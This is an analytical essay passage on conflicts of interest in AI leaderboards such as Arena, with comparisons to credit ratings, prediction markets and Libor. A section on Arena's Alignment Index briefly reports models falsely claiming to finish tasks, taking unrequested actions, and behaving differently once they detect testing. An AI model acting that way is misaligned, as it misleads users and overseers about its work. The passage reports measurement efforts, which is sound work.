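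In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. They used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, to tell when a judge was right to prefer its own. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and much of the time they were right. The preference was harmful when a model's own answer was wrong, and even strong models sometimes still chose it. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced these errors.

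A panel of judges from several developers reduces the effect of any one judge's bias towards its own developer. If one judge in three favours its own developer by eight points and the other two are neutral, the average bias is less than three points. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues at Cohere found that a panel of three smaller models from different developers agreed with human judgements better than a single large model did. The panel also showed less bias towards its members' own model families and cost less than a seventh as much.

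A panel still gives an advantage to the developers that supply its judges. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each supply one judge with the same eight-point bias toward its own developer's models, the biases cancel when those three developers' models compete with each other. But each developer keeps an advantage of almost three points over a developer with no judge on the panel, which is likely to be a smaller company. The venue could exclude judges from comparisons that involve their own developer's models, but then different panels would score different models, and one panel may be stricter than another. A panel also doesn't correct biases that all its judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

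Human graders avoid the direct tie to a developer if they do not know which model produced the work. OpenAI calls human grading "resource-intensive" in its discussion of GDPval, and a venue that reruns its tests for every new model could not use it each time. The venue could instead have people grade a random sample of the comparisons its automated judge grades, and publish how often the two disagreed, separately for each developer's models. Readers could then see whether the judge picked its own developer's models much more often than the people did.

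## Can a leaderboard rank its own customers and investors fairly?

Arena sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. There is no public evidence that any developer has bought a higher place. Arena's founders argue that selling places would be self-defeating, because nobody would pay for evaluations from a venue people did not trust. Credit rating agencies defended their fees with much the same argument for decades, and economists have tested it.

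### From student project to $3.1 billion company

In April 2025 the Berkeley researchers who ran LMArena announced that they were starting a company. Some had recently graduated and wanted to keep working on the site. LMArena admitted it had not fully worked out a business model, but it knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was involved even earlier. Anjney Midha, who worked there, set up a legal entity for the project and gave it grants before the researchers committed to forming a company, according to Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*.

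LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. The venture capital firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the January round (LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*). That round valued the company at $1.7 billion, three times its value seven months earlier (SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026)).

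In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists the other participants as Salesforce Ventures, 01 Advisors, Dell Technologies Capital, Endeavor Catalyst, and several existing investors, including a16z and Felicis.

TechCrunch's podcast description for *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026) uses the word "backers" for the companies that Arena ranks, and mentions money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of the three is a named investor in either of Arena's 2026 funding rounds, so the money is probably customer payments.

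Some of Arena's investors have also funded developers it ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and a16z has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Thinking Machines. Such a fund could gain if Arena ranked one of its other companies too highly. But a fund that owns shares in several rivals has less reason to favour any one of them, and it would also lose money if a scandal ruined Arena.

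### What is for sale

Arena's paid service, AI Evaluations, began in September 2025. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. They get a detailed analysis of how their models performed with Arena's visitors, samples of the votes and conversations behind it, and a guaranteed delivery date. Arena promised flexible prices for nonprofits and for developers of open-weight models.

Visitors can read the leaderboard and use the models for free. When it launched its paid service, LMArena promised to rank all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has described the public leaderboard as a charity and said that developers can't pay to add or remove a model.

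Arena's free site also produces what the company sells, so it isn't purely "charity". Monthly visitors rose from 5 million to 10 million in the first half of 2026, according to the market research firm Sacra, and they had cast 82 million votes in total. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences and sells the figures to the networks.

Arena's annualised revenue grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so Arena was taking in about $8.3 million a month by June. Constantin reported that the chief executive acknowledges this income is not recurring. Customers pay for what they use, so their bills rise with the number of battles, votes and prompts.

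This way of charging gives Arena a financial reason to allow a lot of testing. If the paid service covers most private tests, the limit on variants that Singh and colleagues proposed would now reduce Arena's sales. Money makes the practice harder to give up, but it does not explain how the practice began, because LMArena started testing unreleased models in March 2024, a year and a half before it had anything to sell.

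### Why Arena says it can be trusted

Midha argued for an outside judge when a16z invested in LMArena. He wrote in *Investing in LMArena* (2025) that no company will bet its business on AI systems "evaluated by their own creators". A speaker for Arena likewise said in an interview with Frontier Systems that every game needs a referee because the players have their own incentives.

This is a good argument against letting developers evaluate their own models, but it does not settle who should pay the evaluator. In most professional sports, the league pays referees from money that all the teams bring in, so a team cannot cut a referee's pay after a bad call. Arena's customers each pay it directly, so any of them could spend less after a poor ranking.

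Arena argues that it has more to lose than to gain from favouring a customer. When it became a company, it wrote that neutrality and the trust of its users would "always be essential to the success of our business". A rough calculation shows when this incentive should keep it neutral. In October 2026 investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, about 31 times its annual revenue. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year with Arena and threatens to leave unless its model moves up. At the same multiple, keeping that customer is worth $310 million to Arena's owners. If a scandal would wipe out the company's entire value, moving the model up is profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below about 9%. If a scandal would wipe out only half, the threshold rises to about 17%.

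The customer in this example is invented, and real people do not decide whether to be honest by calculating the payoff. But the example shows that reputation protects a ranking only to the extent that outsiders can detect favours. Anyone can try two public models and see whether the higher-ranked one seems worse, so people would probably notice a large favour, but they might miss a shift of five places among models with nearly equal scores.

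### How bond issuers came to pay for their own ratings

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the issuer (the company borrowing the money) is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. They originally earned their money from investors, who subscribed to printed manuals of ratings. In the early 1970s Moody's and S&P began charging the issuers instead. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a manual without paying for it; a leaderboard on a website is even easier to copy.

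Under issuer-pays, an agency may bend its standards and raise a rating to keep a customer, which economists call catering. Ratings shopping, the bond market's version of best-of-N selection, can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, presents a model in which each credit rating agency honestly estimates a bond's quality. The estimates are right on average, but each contains some random error. The issuer sees them and chooses which to publish before selling the bond.

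Suppose a bond deserves 70 points out of 100, and each of three agencies is equally likely to rate it 60, 70 or 80. Each agency's ratings average 70, so none is biased. The issuer pays for all three ratings and publishes the highest.

There are 27 equally likely combinations of three ratings. In only one of them do all three agencies say 60, so that the issuer has nothing better to show. In seven the highest rating is 70, and in the other 19 at least one agency says 80. The average published rating is therefore

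(1 × 60 + 7 × 70 + 19 × 80) / 27 = 76.7.

Investors see ratings that are almost seven points too high on average, even though no agency has done anything wrong. The table shows the same calculation for fewer agencies, and for a simpler bond where an agency's error is at most one point.

| Ratings the issuer can choose from | Average published rating, errors of up to 1 point | Average published rating, errors of up to 10 points |
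|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| 3 | 70.7 | 76.7 |

The two columns illustrate Skreta and Veldkamp's point about complexity. When a bond is simple, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by hiding a rating. It may even prefer to publish them all, because investors pay more for a bond when they are surer of its value. When a bond is hard to judge, the ratings differ more, and the issuer gains by shopping for the highest one. More competition among agencies makes the problem worse, as each column shows from top to bottom, because every new agency gives the issuer another chance at a rating that is high by luck.

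An investor who knew that the issuer had picked the highest of three ratings could subtract 6.7 points and be right on average. The harm comes from investors not knowing how many ratings the issuer left out.

A developer does something similar when it runs a finished model on 20 benchmarks and puts the best eight results in its launch announcement. Models are hard to judge and venues often rate them differently, so the developer has many results to choose from. The remedy here is fairly simple, since readers can ignore the announcement and look at venues that publish every public model's score whether or not the developer approves.

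### What economists found

Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970 and S&P did the same in 1974, which created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same set of almost 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were still paying S&P, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

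S&P became more generous only towards bonds where it had more reason to be, namely those with larger expected fees or lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain this pattern, so the study is good evidence that the source of the money affected the ratings. It is weaker evidence that the ratings became less accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before.

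Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn looked at accuracy more directly in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). A third agency, Fitch, grew rapidly from the late 1990s and gained more market share in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Those ratings also predicted defaults less accurately and matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely. Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts higher published ratings when there are more agencies to choose from, but it assumes that every agency stays honest. A decline in the quality of the two older agencies' own ratings looks more like catering to the companies they rate.

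The rating agencies' worst failures were in mortgage securities, which are bonds backed by bundles of home loans. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Fees don't explain all of this, because much of it resulted from a collapse in house prices that the agencies' models had not anticipated.

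Credit rating agencies do seem to have favoured some customers. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared securities from large issuers, which brought the agencies the most business, with securities from small ones. Between 2004 and 2006, investors demanded higher interest on the large issuers' securities than on similar ones with the same rating from small issuers, and the large issuers' securities later lost more of their value. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examined a related kind of security and found that agencies departed from their own models to award higher ratings when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

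There is also evidence that concern for reputation restrains rating agencies from favouring their customers. In a 2003 paper, Federal Reserve economists Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison studied about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. They reasoned that an agency protecting its customers, the bond issuers, would delay downgrades until well after bond prices had fallen. The agencies' behaviour was much more consistent with protecting their reputations than with pleasing issuers.

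That paper appeared a few years before the mortgage crisis, and both results can be right. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds. Most of them provide little of an agency's income, and investors know a good deal about them. A few banks created a large share of the mortgage securities, which were new and hard to understand. Concern for their reputation seems to have restrained the agencies when mistakes were easy to see and no single customer provided much of their income.

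An honest competitor with a different source of income can help too. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to companies' actual credit risk after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. Xia argues that S&P worried more about its reputation once investors could compare its ratings with independent ones. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite effect when the new competitor also charged issuers.

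### Is Arena like a rating agency?

The most important difference is what the customer wants. A bond issuer pays for a public rating and wants a high one. A developer that pays Arena to test an unfinished model needs to know how good the model is, so a flattering result would waste its money. In the paid service, Arena and its customers therefore mostly share an interest in accuracy.

Once the model is released, the developer now wants a high public rank. It is also still buying private tests from Arena, which gives Arena a reason to keep it happy even though ranks are not for sale. This tie is looser than the one between an issuer and a rating agency.

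Arena also has less control over the outcome than a rating agency. An analyst at Moody's could propose a higher grade, whereas Arena's scores come from strangers' votes. To favour a customer, Arena would have to do so through its rules, for example by discarding some votes as suspicious or changing how the ranking adjusts for a model's style. Arena publishes much of its method but, as with the stock exchanges, outsiders cannot see every decision it makes in applying that method.

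On the other hand, investors eventually learn whether a bond's issuer pays, which tests the rating. No comparable event shows that a model ranked fifth should have been ninth. Users may disagree with the ranking, but tastes differ, and Arena can fairly answer that its voters preferred the model. Arena's income may also depend heavily on a few large developers, as the rating agencies' mortgage business depended on a few banks, but its published revenue figures don't show how much each customer spends.

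The evidence from credit ratings is therefore a reason to watch how Arena treats its largest customers, but it does not show that Arena has favoured them.

### Arena begins to rank its customers on safety

Arena released an Alignment Index alongside its October 2026 funding to measure how far AI systems depart from what people want in real use. IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Arena argued that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena also argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in practice, and said it was starting to take on that role.

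The index measures whether a model takes actions the user didn't request, misattributes statements, or claims to have finished a task when it hasn't. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. OpenAI is a customer, but if TechCrunch is right, so is Anthropic, and the order isn't evidence for or against favouritism.

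Ranking models on honesty gives developers a stronger motive to put pressure on Arena than ranking them on writing style does, because regulators and corporate buyers may question a developer about a low honesty ranking.

Arena published a second safety ranking on 3 December, this time for AI agents. It picked 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Arena gave each model each request five times in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) with no internet connection, and other AI models judged whether it had complied. On average the models complied in about 15% of runs. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, according to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026).

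All 15 models in this ranking are open-weight, so it does not yet cover the closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which include the main products of some of Arena's best-known customers. Arena calls the ranking a preview and intends to test closed models by the same method next. It may have started with open-weight models simply because anyone can run them in a sandbox without the developer's cooperation. The winner and Arena share an investor, a16z, but that is no evidence of bias, given that the whole procedure ran on automated tests that Arena has described publicly.

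A better test of Arena's independence will come when the closed models are added. If a large customer does badly and Arena publishes the result promptly, without a late change to its method, that will be evidence that it is independent. A long delay would be harder to interpret.

### Meta's share of Scale AI

Being half owned by a ranked developer creates a different conflict of interest from selling services to one. In June 2025, Meta acquired 49% of Scale AI in a deal that valued the company at about $29 billion. Scale's main business is training data, but it also runs leaderboards, and the tests it makes are influential. It built Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of very difficult academic questions, with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond, which comes from that exam, in its Intelligence Index.

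Meta already held a small stake in Scale when the exam came out in January 2025, having joined a $1 billion funding round in May 2024. The 2025 deal gave it a much larger interest in Scale's later work, such as revisions, new tests and the running of the leaderboards. Meta's shares carry no votes, but Alexandr Wang, who left his job as Scale's chief executive to join Meta, kept his seat on Scale's board at the time of the deal. As a director, he could learn about Scale's plans.

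Scale said it would remain independent and would not give Meta its other customers' data. But within weeks, Google and OpenAI moved to reduce or end their work with Scale. They mainly worried that Meta would learn what data they were buying, and hence what they were building. They did not accuse Scale of changing any ranking.

Scale later appointed a new chief executive, cut about 14% of its staff and, in September 2025, launched its own arena, SEAL Showdown, but none of these changes made its leaderboards more independent of Meta. SEAL Showdown compares models by region, profession and age group, using votes from contributors in more than 100 countries (Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025)).

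There is no public evidence that Scale has favoured Meta's models. Researchers could check by comparing Meta's ranks at Scale with its ranks on similar tests elsewhere, before and after June 2025. A rise only at Scale would be suspicious, but with only a handful of Meta releases to compare, slight favouritism could easily be mistaken for chance. A clear rule keeping Meta's staff and Scale's board away from the leaderboards would be more useful, because it would reassure people before anything had gone wrong.

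### Other ways to pay for a ranking

The oldest alternative is to charge readers, as rating agencies once did. Artificial Analysis partly funds itself this way, by selling subscriptions to corporate buyers. A subscriber choosing a model wants accurate rankings, and Xia's results suggest that even a small reader-funded venue can improve how other venues behave.

The weakness of charging readers is that they don't need to pay. Skreta and Veldkamp concluded that having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but the market for information might collapse because investors who had not paid could benefit from what the others learned. Artificial Analysis gives its main rankings away, which attracts subscribers for its more detailed reports but limits what it can charge for. It also sells private benchmarking to AI companies, so it has some of Arena's conflict of interest.

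A leaderboard funded by subscriptions can still have other ties to AI developers. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index and a list of risks it had developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both release their own AI models. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis explains that its industry partners identified the harms of most concern, and that the first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. This narrow scope gives a partner little room to tilt the list in its favour. The partners' views will matter more as the index expands to contested subjects such as bias and manipulation.

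An ordinary decision about method in the same index can also favor one group of developers. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without any added safety filters. A closed model can therefore get credit for a filter that blocks a request before the model answers it. This is a reasonable way to imitate what a determined attacker would face, and there is no sign that money influenced it. However, the index does not compare the models alone, as some readers may expect.

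METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from AI companies, so no developer can threaten to cancel a contract. But it is vulnerable because developers give it free computing and access to their models. If a thorough evaluation uses $200,000 worth of computing, METR would struggle to replace that after a falling-out with the developer. It could pay the normal price for every test, but would then have to raise more money or evaluate fewer models.

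Donors have interests too. Many foundations and individuals who fund AI evaluation worry about AI risk and may prefer to support work that finds danger. A nonprofit that repeatedly reported that models were harmless might find it harder to raise money. Donor funding therefore doesn't make a venue neutral, but the pressure it creates is opposite to the pressure from developers, which is useful when readers can compare the two.

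Public funding lets an evaluator avoid depending on customers or investors. The UK AI Security Institute, a part of the British government set up in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It doesn't need to sell anything to developers, and few nonprofits could match a government's budget.

However, a government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. In 2025 Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their technology in public services and encouraging investment in the country. The institute also relied at first on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily, so a company that disliked its findings could share less. Ministers can change the institute's priorities too, and in February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The institute also doesn't publish what most readers want from Arena, which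 is an up-to-date ranking of ordinary usefulness that can help a company choose between two chatbots.

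## How close is a model ranking to a financial market?

Stock exchanges and rating agencies are a useful guide to AI rankings only where the people involved are in similar positions. The table matches the main roles in financial markets to those in AI rankings.

| Stock market | AI ranking | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Venue, such as the New York Stock Exchange | Operator, such as Arena or Epoch AI | Well: both set the rules and publish the results |
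| Specialist | No counterpart | A developer whose model grades its rivals comes closest |
| Affiliate | Ranked developer that owns the venue, such as Google with Kaggle | Well, but few developers own a venue |
| Customer | Voter or buyer | Poorly: voters supply the data and buyers rely on the result |
| Company whose shares trade | Ranked developer | Partly: a listed company does not normally run or design its exchange |
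| Regulator, such as the SEC | No counterpart | No agency supervises AI rankings |

A stock-market customer sends the orders, pays the commission and loses money if the venue cheats, but in AI rankings these roles are split among different groups. Arena's visitors vote for free, developers pay for evaluations, and companies that use its ranking to choose a model suffer if it is wrong. A fund that distrusted Pipeline could take its orders and commissions elsewhere, whereas a company that distrusts Arena has usually paid it nothing and so has little business to withdraw.

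### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A specialist who traded ahead of a customer broke binding rules about whose order came first, and the SEC could make his firm give back its gains. A leaderboard's reader usually has no contract with the venue, which may owe her no duty. But a venue can create obligations by making promises. Arena has promised to rank all released models by the same method regardless of commercial interest, and US consumer law bans deceptive claims in business. If a venue secretly broke such a promise, a regulator could build a case like the one against Pipeline, which was about what the company told its customers. No regulator appears to have tried this with an AI ranking.

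Losses are also easier to count in a stock market. The SEC could put the harm from specialists at $158 million because each improper trade had a price and a number of shares. If Arena's ranking put a model 10 points too high, voters would choose it over an equally ranked rival about 49% of the time instead of 50%, and nobody knows how much money that difference would cost buyers. A buyer could get a rough figure by running both models on its own work. If the better one would have saved 200 hours of corrections at $50 an hour, choosing the wrong one cost $10,000. Adding up such losses for thousands of buyers would take data that nobody collects.

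Whether 1,000 shares sold at $100.29 is a matter of fact, but which model is "best" depends on what the venue measures. Arena can rank models with or without style control, a correction for features such as an answer's length and formatting. The two rankings can have different leaders without either being dishonest, so a venue accused of favouritism can often say that it was measuring something else. The difference from finance is smaller than it may seem, because each vote on Arena is also a fact, and someone with all the records could check whether the company followed its own method. And although Pipeline's trades were facts, the pool judged their quality by a 20-minute average that its affiliate knew about.

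Anyone with a website and some computing credit can start a leaderboard, while a US stock exchange must register with the SEC. Easy entry should limit bias, because rivals can replace a biased venue, but a new arena needs many voters before developers care about its results, much as Pipeline needed orders to attract more orders. Scale AI started a rival arena, where unpaid volunteers vote and get free access to models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month, according to a Scale product manager quoted by Bloomberg. Most small venues cannot offer that. Attention has stayed on a few rankings, so a biased one could keep its influence for some time. Fixed benchmarks don't need voters, so a small venue can more easily use one to publish a result that contradicts a famous ranking.

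Separating ranking venues from developers would also be harder than reducing the specialists' role on the New York exchange. Many firms had the money to trade shares, so the exchange could cut the specialists' privileges and rely more on others, but only Google can supply Gemini. Developers also employ many of the people who know how to write a hard test, and they have paid for tests that venues struggled to fund. Cutting every tie would leave fewer difficult benchmarks and fewer checks on models before release. Still, a venue can test a released model through the developer's public service at the ordinary price. It needs the developer's goodwill mainly for discounts and early access.

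These differences make a leaderboard more like a financial index than an exchange. An index is a published number that other people use in their decisions and contracts, and traders already use Arena's leaderboard this way.

### Contracts that pay on the top model

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. Two of the best-known prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, offer contracts on which model or company will lead Arena's text leaderboard.

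Each Kalshi contract names a model and pays if that model is first by "Rank (UB)" at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on the chosen date, according to the contract terms, *TOPMODEL*. Rank (UB) is the best position in a model's rank spread, so several models can share first place. Kalshi breaks ties by Arena score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release date.

Polymarket's main contract names a company instead, and any eligible model from that company can win. Polymarket checks the ranking at noon, two hours after Kalshi. It uses the ranking with style control off and breaks ties by score, including decimals that the leaderboard does not display. If the scores are still equal, Polymarket uses alphabetical order, so Google would beat xAI, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* Polymarket has also offered a separate contract on the ranking with style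 control on.

These contracts pay one side in full and the other nothing, even when the gap in score is too small to mean much.

The terms have also changed. In October 2025 Polymarket paid on the highest Arena score (Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*), whereas its 2026 contracts use rank as the first criterion. In the brokerage app Robinhood's contract for the end of 2025, every outcome settled as "No" if there was a tie for first place (Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*). By May 2026 Robinhood's contracts used the same tie-breaks as Kalshi's.

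The monthly trading volumes in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi from August 2025 to October 2026. Polymarket's monthly volume peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and had fallen to about $4 million by October 2026. DeFi Rate promotes betting apps, but it takes these figures from the two markets' own data. Less money was at risk than the totals suggest, because the same contract can change hands many times and Kalshi counts each contract at its full $1 value.

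Polymarket and Kalshi can settle the same month differently. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but all of Kalshi's contracts settled as "No" because none of the three models Kalshi had listed came first.

Both markets rely on a single reading of the leaderboard. Kalshi's cryptocurrency contracts instead settle on an average of prices taken every second for a minute, and some drop the highest and lowest 20% first, according to the index firm CF Benchmarks. Averaging over a minute would make little difference to Arena's slow-moving scores, but averaging over several weeks would make a well-timed release less valuable.

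### What a private score is worth

One day in May 2026, Robinhood's *Top AI this week* priced a contract on Claude at 97 cents and contracts on ChatGPT and Gemini at 3 cents each. In a hypothetical case, a developer whose contract costs 3 cents is privately testing a code-named model. An employee learns that the model has scored 16 points above the public leader after 3,000 battles, and that the company plans to release it before the contract's date.

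The employee cannot be sure of winning. If the model is the best of 27 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 4 points of its lead are probably luck, which leaves 12. A new score based on 3,000 fresh votes would typically differ from this estimate by about 9 points. If we treat the leader's score as exact, the model therefore has roughly a 92% chance of finishing first. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the release will be delayed, the overall chance falls to about 73%.

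At 3 cents each, 25,000 contracts cost $750 and pay $25,000 if the model wins. The employee's expected profit is

0.73 × $25,000 − $750 = $17,500.

An outsider who correctly estimated the chance at 3% from public information would expect to make nothing. The employee's profit comes from other traders, who may have interpreted the public evidence correctly.

Few people would sell that many contracts at 3 cents, and buying them would push up the price. Kalshi also sets a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per outcome for each trader. In US futures markets, a trader who reaches such a level can normally keep buying, though the exchange may question them and tell them to stop.

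Trading on bad news would earn much less at these prices. Someone who knew that every challenger had done badly could buy 25,000 Claude contracts for $24,250 and make at most $750.

Arena's own staff could have a larger advantage than any developer's employee, because Arena holds the private scores of all the developers that test with it. Some insiders could also influence the result. A manager at a developer could bring a release forward by a day, and Arena decides when a score is ready to publish. Kalshi's terms exclude revisions made after a contract expires, so if Arena corrects a mistake later, the settlement stays the same.

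Outsiders might try to influence the votes. For a model that has won half of its 3,000 battles, about 43 extra wins would raise its score by 5 points. To add those wins, a trader would have to wait for the model to appear, recognise it from its answers and get past Arena's checks on voting. Someone with tens of thousands of dollars at stake might think that worth the effort.

### Insider trading on AI companies

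Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over a leaderboard contract. The closest case concerns Google's annual list of popular searches, another ranking that a technology company compiled in private.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he looked up confidential data with an internal tool and then traded on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". He allegedly risked about $2.75 million between mid-October and early December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. In September 2026 his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

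Gizmodo's *Polymarket user accused of $1 million insider trade on Google search markets* reported that the same account had earlier made more than $150,000 by picking the launch day of Google's Gemini 3.0. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* found four accounts that together made over $13,000 on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. A lucky guess could explain either win. But release dates also matter to leaderboard contracts, so advance knowledge of them could be useful in both kinds of market.

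Kalshi began requiring employment checks for traders in sensitive markets in June 2026 (Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*). These checks would suit leaderboard contracts, since most people who see private scores work for a few companies, but they would not stop an employee from passing a score to a friend.

The affiliate problem has also reappeared in prediction markets. Some have their own trading arms, which regulators are now examining, according to Yang's *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms*.

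### Why this recalls Libor

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an interest rate that determined payments on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each working day, a panel of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. The organiser dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

The banks held contracts whose value depended on Libor. With 16 banks on the panel, Libor was the average of the middle eight estimates. If one of those eight banks raised its estimate by 0.04 percentage points and stayed in the middle group, Libor rose by 0.005 points. A bank due to receive Libor on $10 billion for three months would gain about $125,000 from that rise.

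Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to nudge them up or down. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates to look healthier than they were. That second motive is closer to an AI developer's usual one, since a high rank mainly benefits the developer's reputation.

Barclays paid about $450 million to British and American authorities in 2012, and UBS paid about $1.5 billion later that year in settlements with authorities in several countries. Royal Bank of Scotland paid about $610 million in 2013 and Deutsche Bank $2.5 billion in 2015. Cases against individuals were less secure. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader who had spent more than five years in prison, because the trial judge had misdirected the jury.

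Arena's scores are harder to move than Libor was in one respect, because they come from many voters, most of whom presumably have no money on the result, while Libor came from a few banks that did. A developer does not submit scores, but it chooses which variant to release and when. If its employees hold contracts on the ranking, they are in much the same position as a trader who held Libor contracts and had a friend submitting the bank's rates.

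### What IOSCO asks of a benchmark

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, responded to the scandal with its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013). "Benchmark" here means a financial reference figure such as Libor, not a test for AI models. The 19 principles are voluntary, and most are addressed to the administrator, the organisation that produces the figure.

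An administrator should have written policies for finding and managing conflicts of interest, and should disclose the important ones. It should protect confidential data and make sure the staff who determine the benchmark do not earn more when it moves in a particular direction. If the benchmark depends on submissions, the submitters should follow a code of conduct. For Arena, these rules would cover who can see private scores and whether those people may trade on them.

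The principles on methodology call for the administrator to publish enough detail for users to understand how it produces the figure and judge whether the figure suits their purpose. The administrator should also explain important changes and consult users about them. Arena already does much of this through its public policy and changelog.

An audit trail is a record that lets someone reconstruct a decision later. IOSCO asks administrators to keep records for five years of the data they used, the reasons for any judgement they exercised or departure from normal procedure, and the names of the people involved. A complete trail for Arena would include rejected votes and private variants, which outsiders cannot see now.

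IOSCO also prefers figures that come from real transactions. Banking Day's *IOSCO finalises benchmark principles* reports that Australia's financial markets association stopped asking banks for submissions to its main short-term interest rate and took the rate from the market, which removed the banks' conflict of interest. Arena's votes are closer to market data than to bankers' estimates, but developers' choices still determine which models get votes.

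### Does financial law reach a leaderboard?

The European Union made many of IOSCO's ideas binding in its Benchmarks Regulation of 2016. The regulation defines an index broadly, as a published figure regularly calculated from prices, surveys or other values, so a score based on votes might qualify. But an index becomes a benchmark only if certain financial instruments or contracts depend on it, or if investment funds use it in particular ways. Since January 2026, most of the duties have applied only to the largest benchmarks and a few special types, such as climate benchmarks. The usual threshold is €50 billion of financial products, hundreds of times the total trading on Arena's leaderboard over 15 months.

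EU benchmark law therefore almost certainly places no duties on Arena today. Whether an AI leaderboard could ever count as an index under the regulation is untested.

The United States has no general licensing system for benchmark administrators. Its futures regulator, the CFTC, instead supervises the exchange that lists a contract. The exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" (Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC regulatory developments on prediction markets and event contracts*), so Kalshi must show that a contract on Arena's ranking meets this standard. In March 2026 the CFTC's staff urged exchanges to take particular care over contracts that depend on one person or a small group (Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*). The staff's examples came from sport, but a contract on a release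 date that a few executives can change raises a similar concern.

The CFTC's Rule 180.1 also covers people who trade on important nonpublic information in breach of an existing duty, according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove. The rule could apply to an Arena or developer employee who had promised to keep private scores confidential. It probably would not apply to a visitor who recognised a code-named model from its writing style, because she had made no such promise.

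All this depends on whether the contracts are swaps, a class of financial contract that the CFTC regulates. The legal definition includes contracts that pay out on an event that could have economic consequences. The CFTC alleges that the contracts Spagnuolo traded were swaps, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

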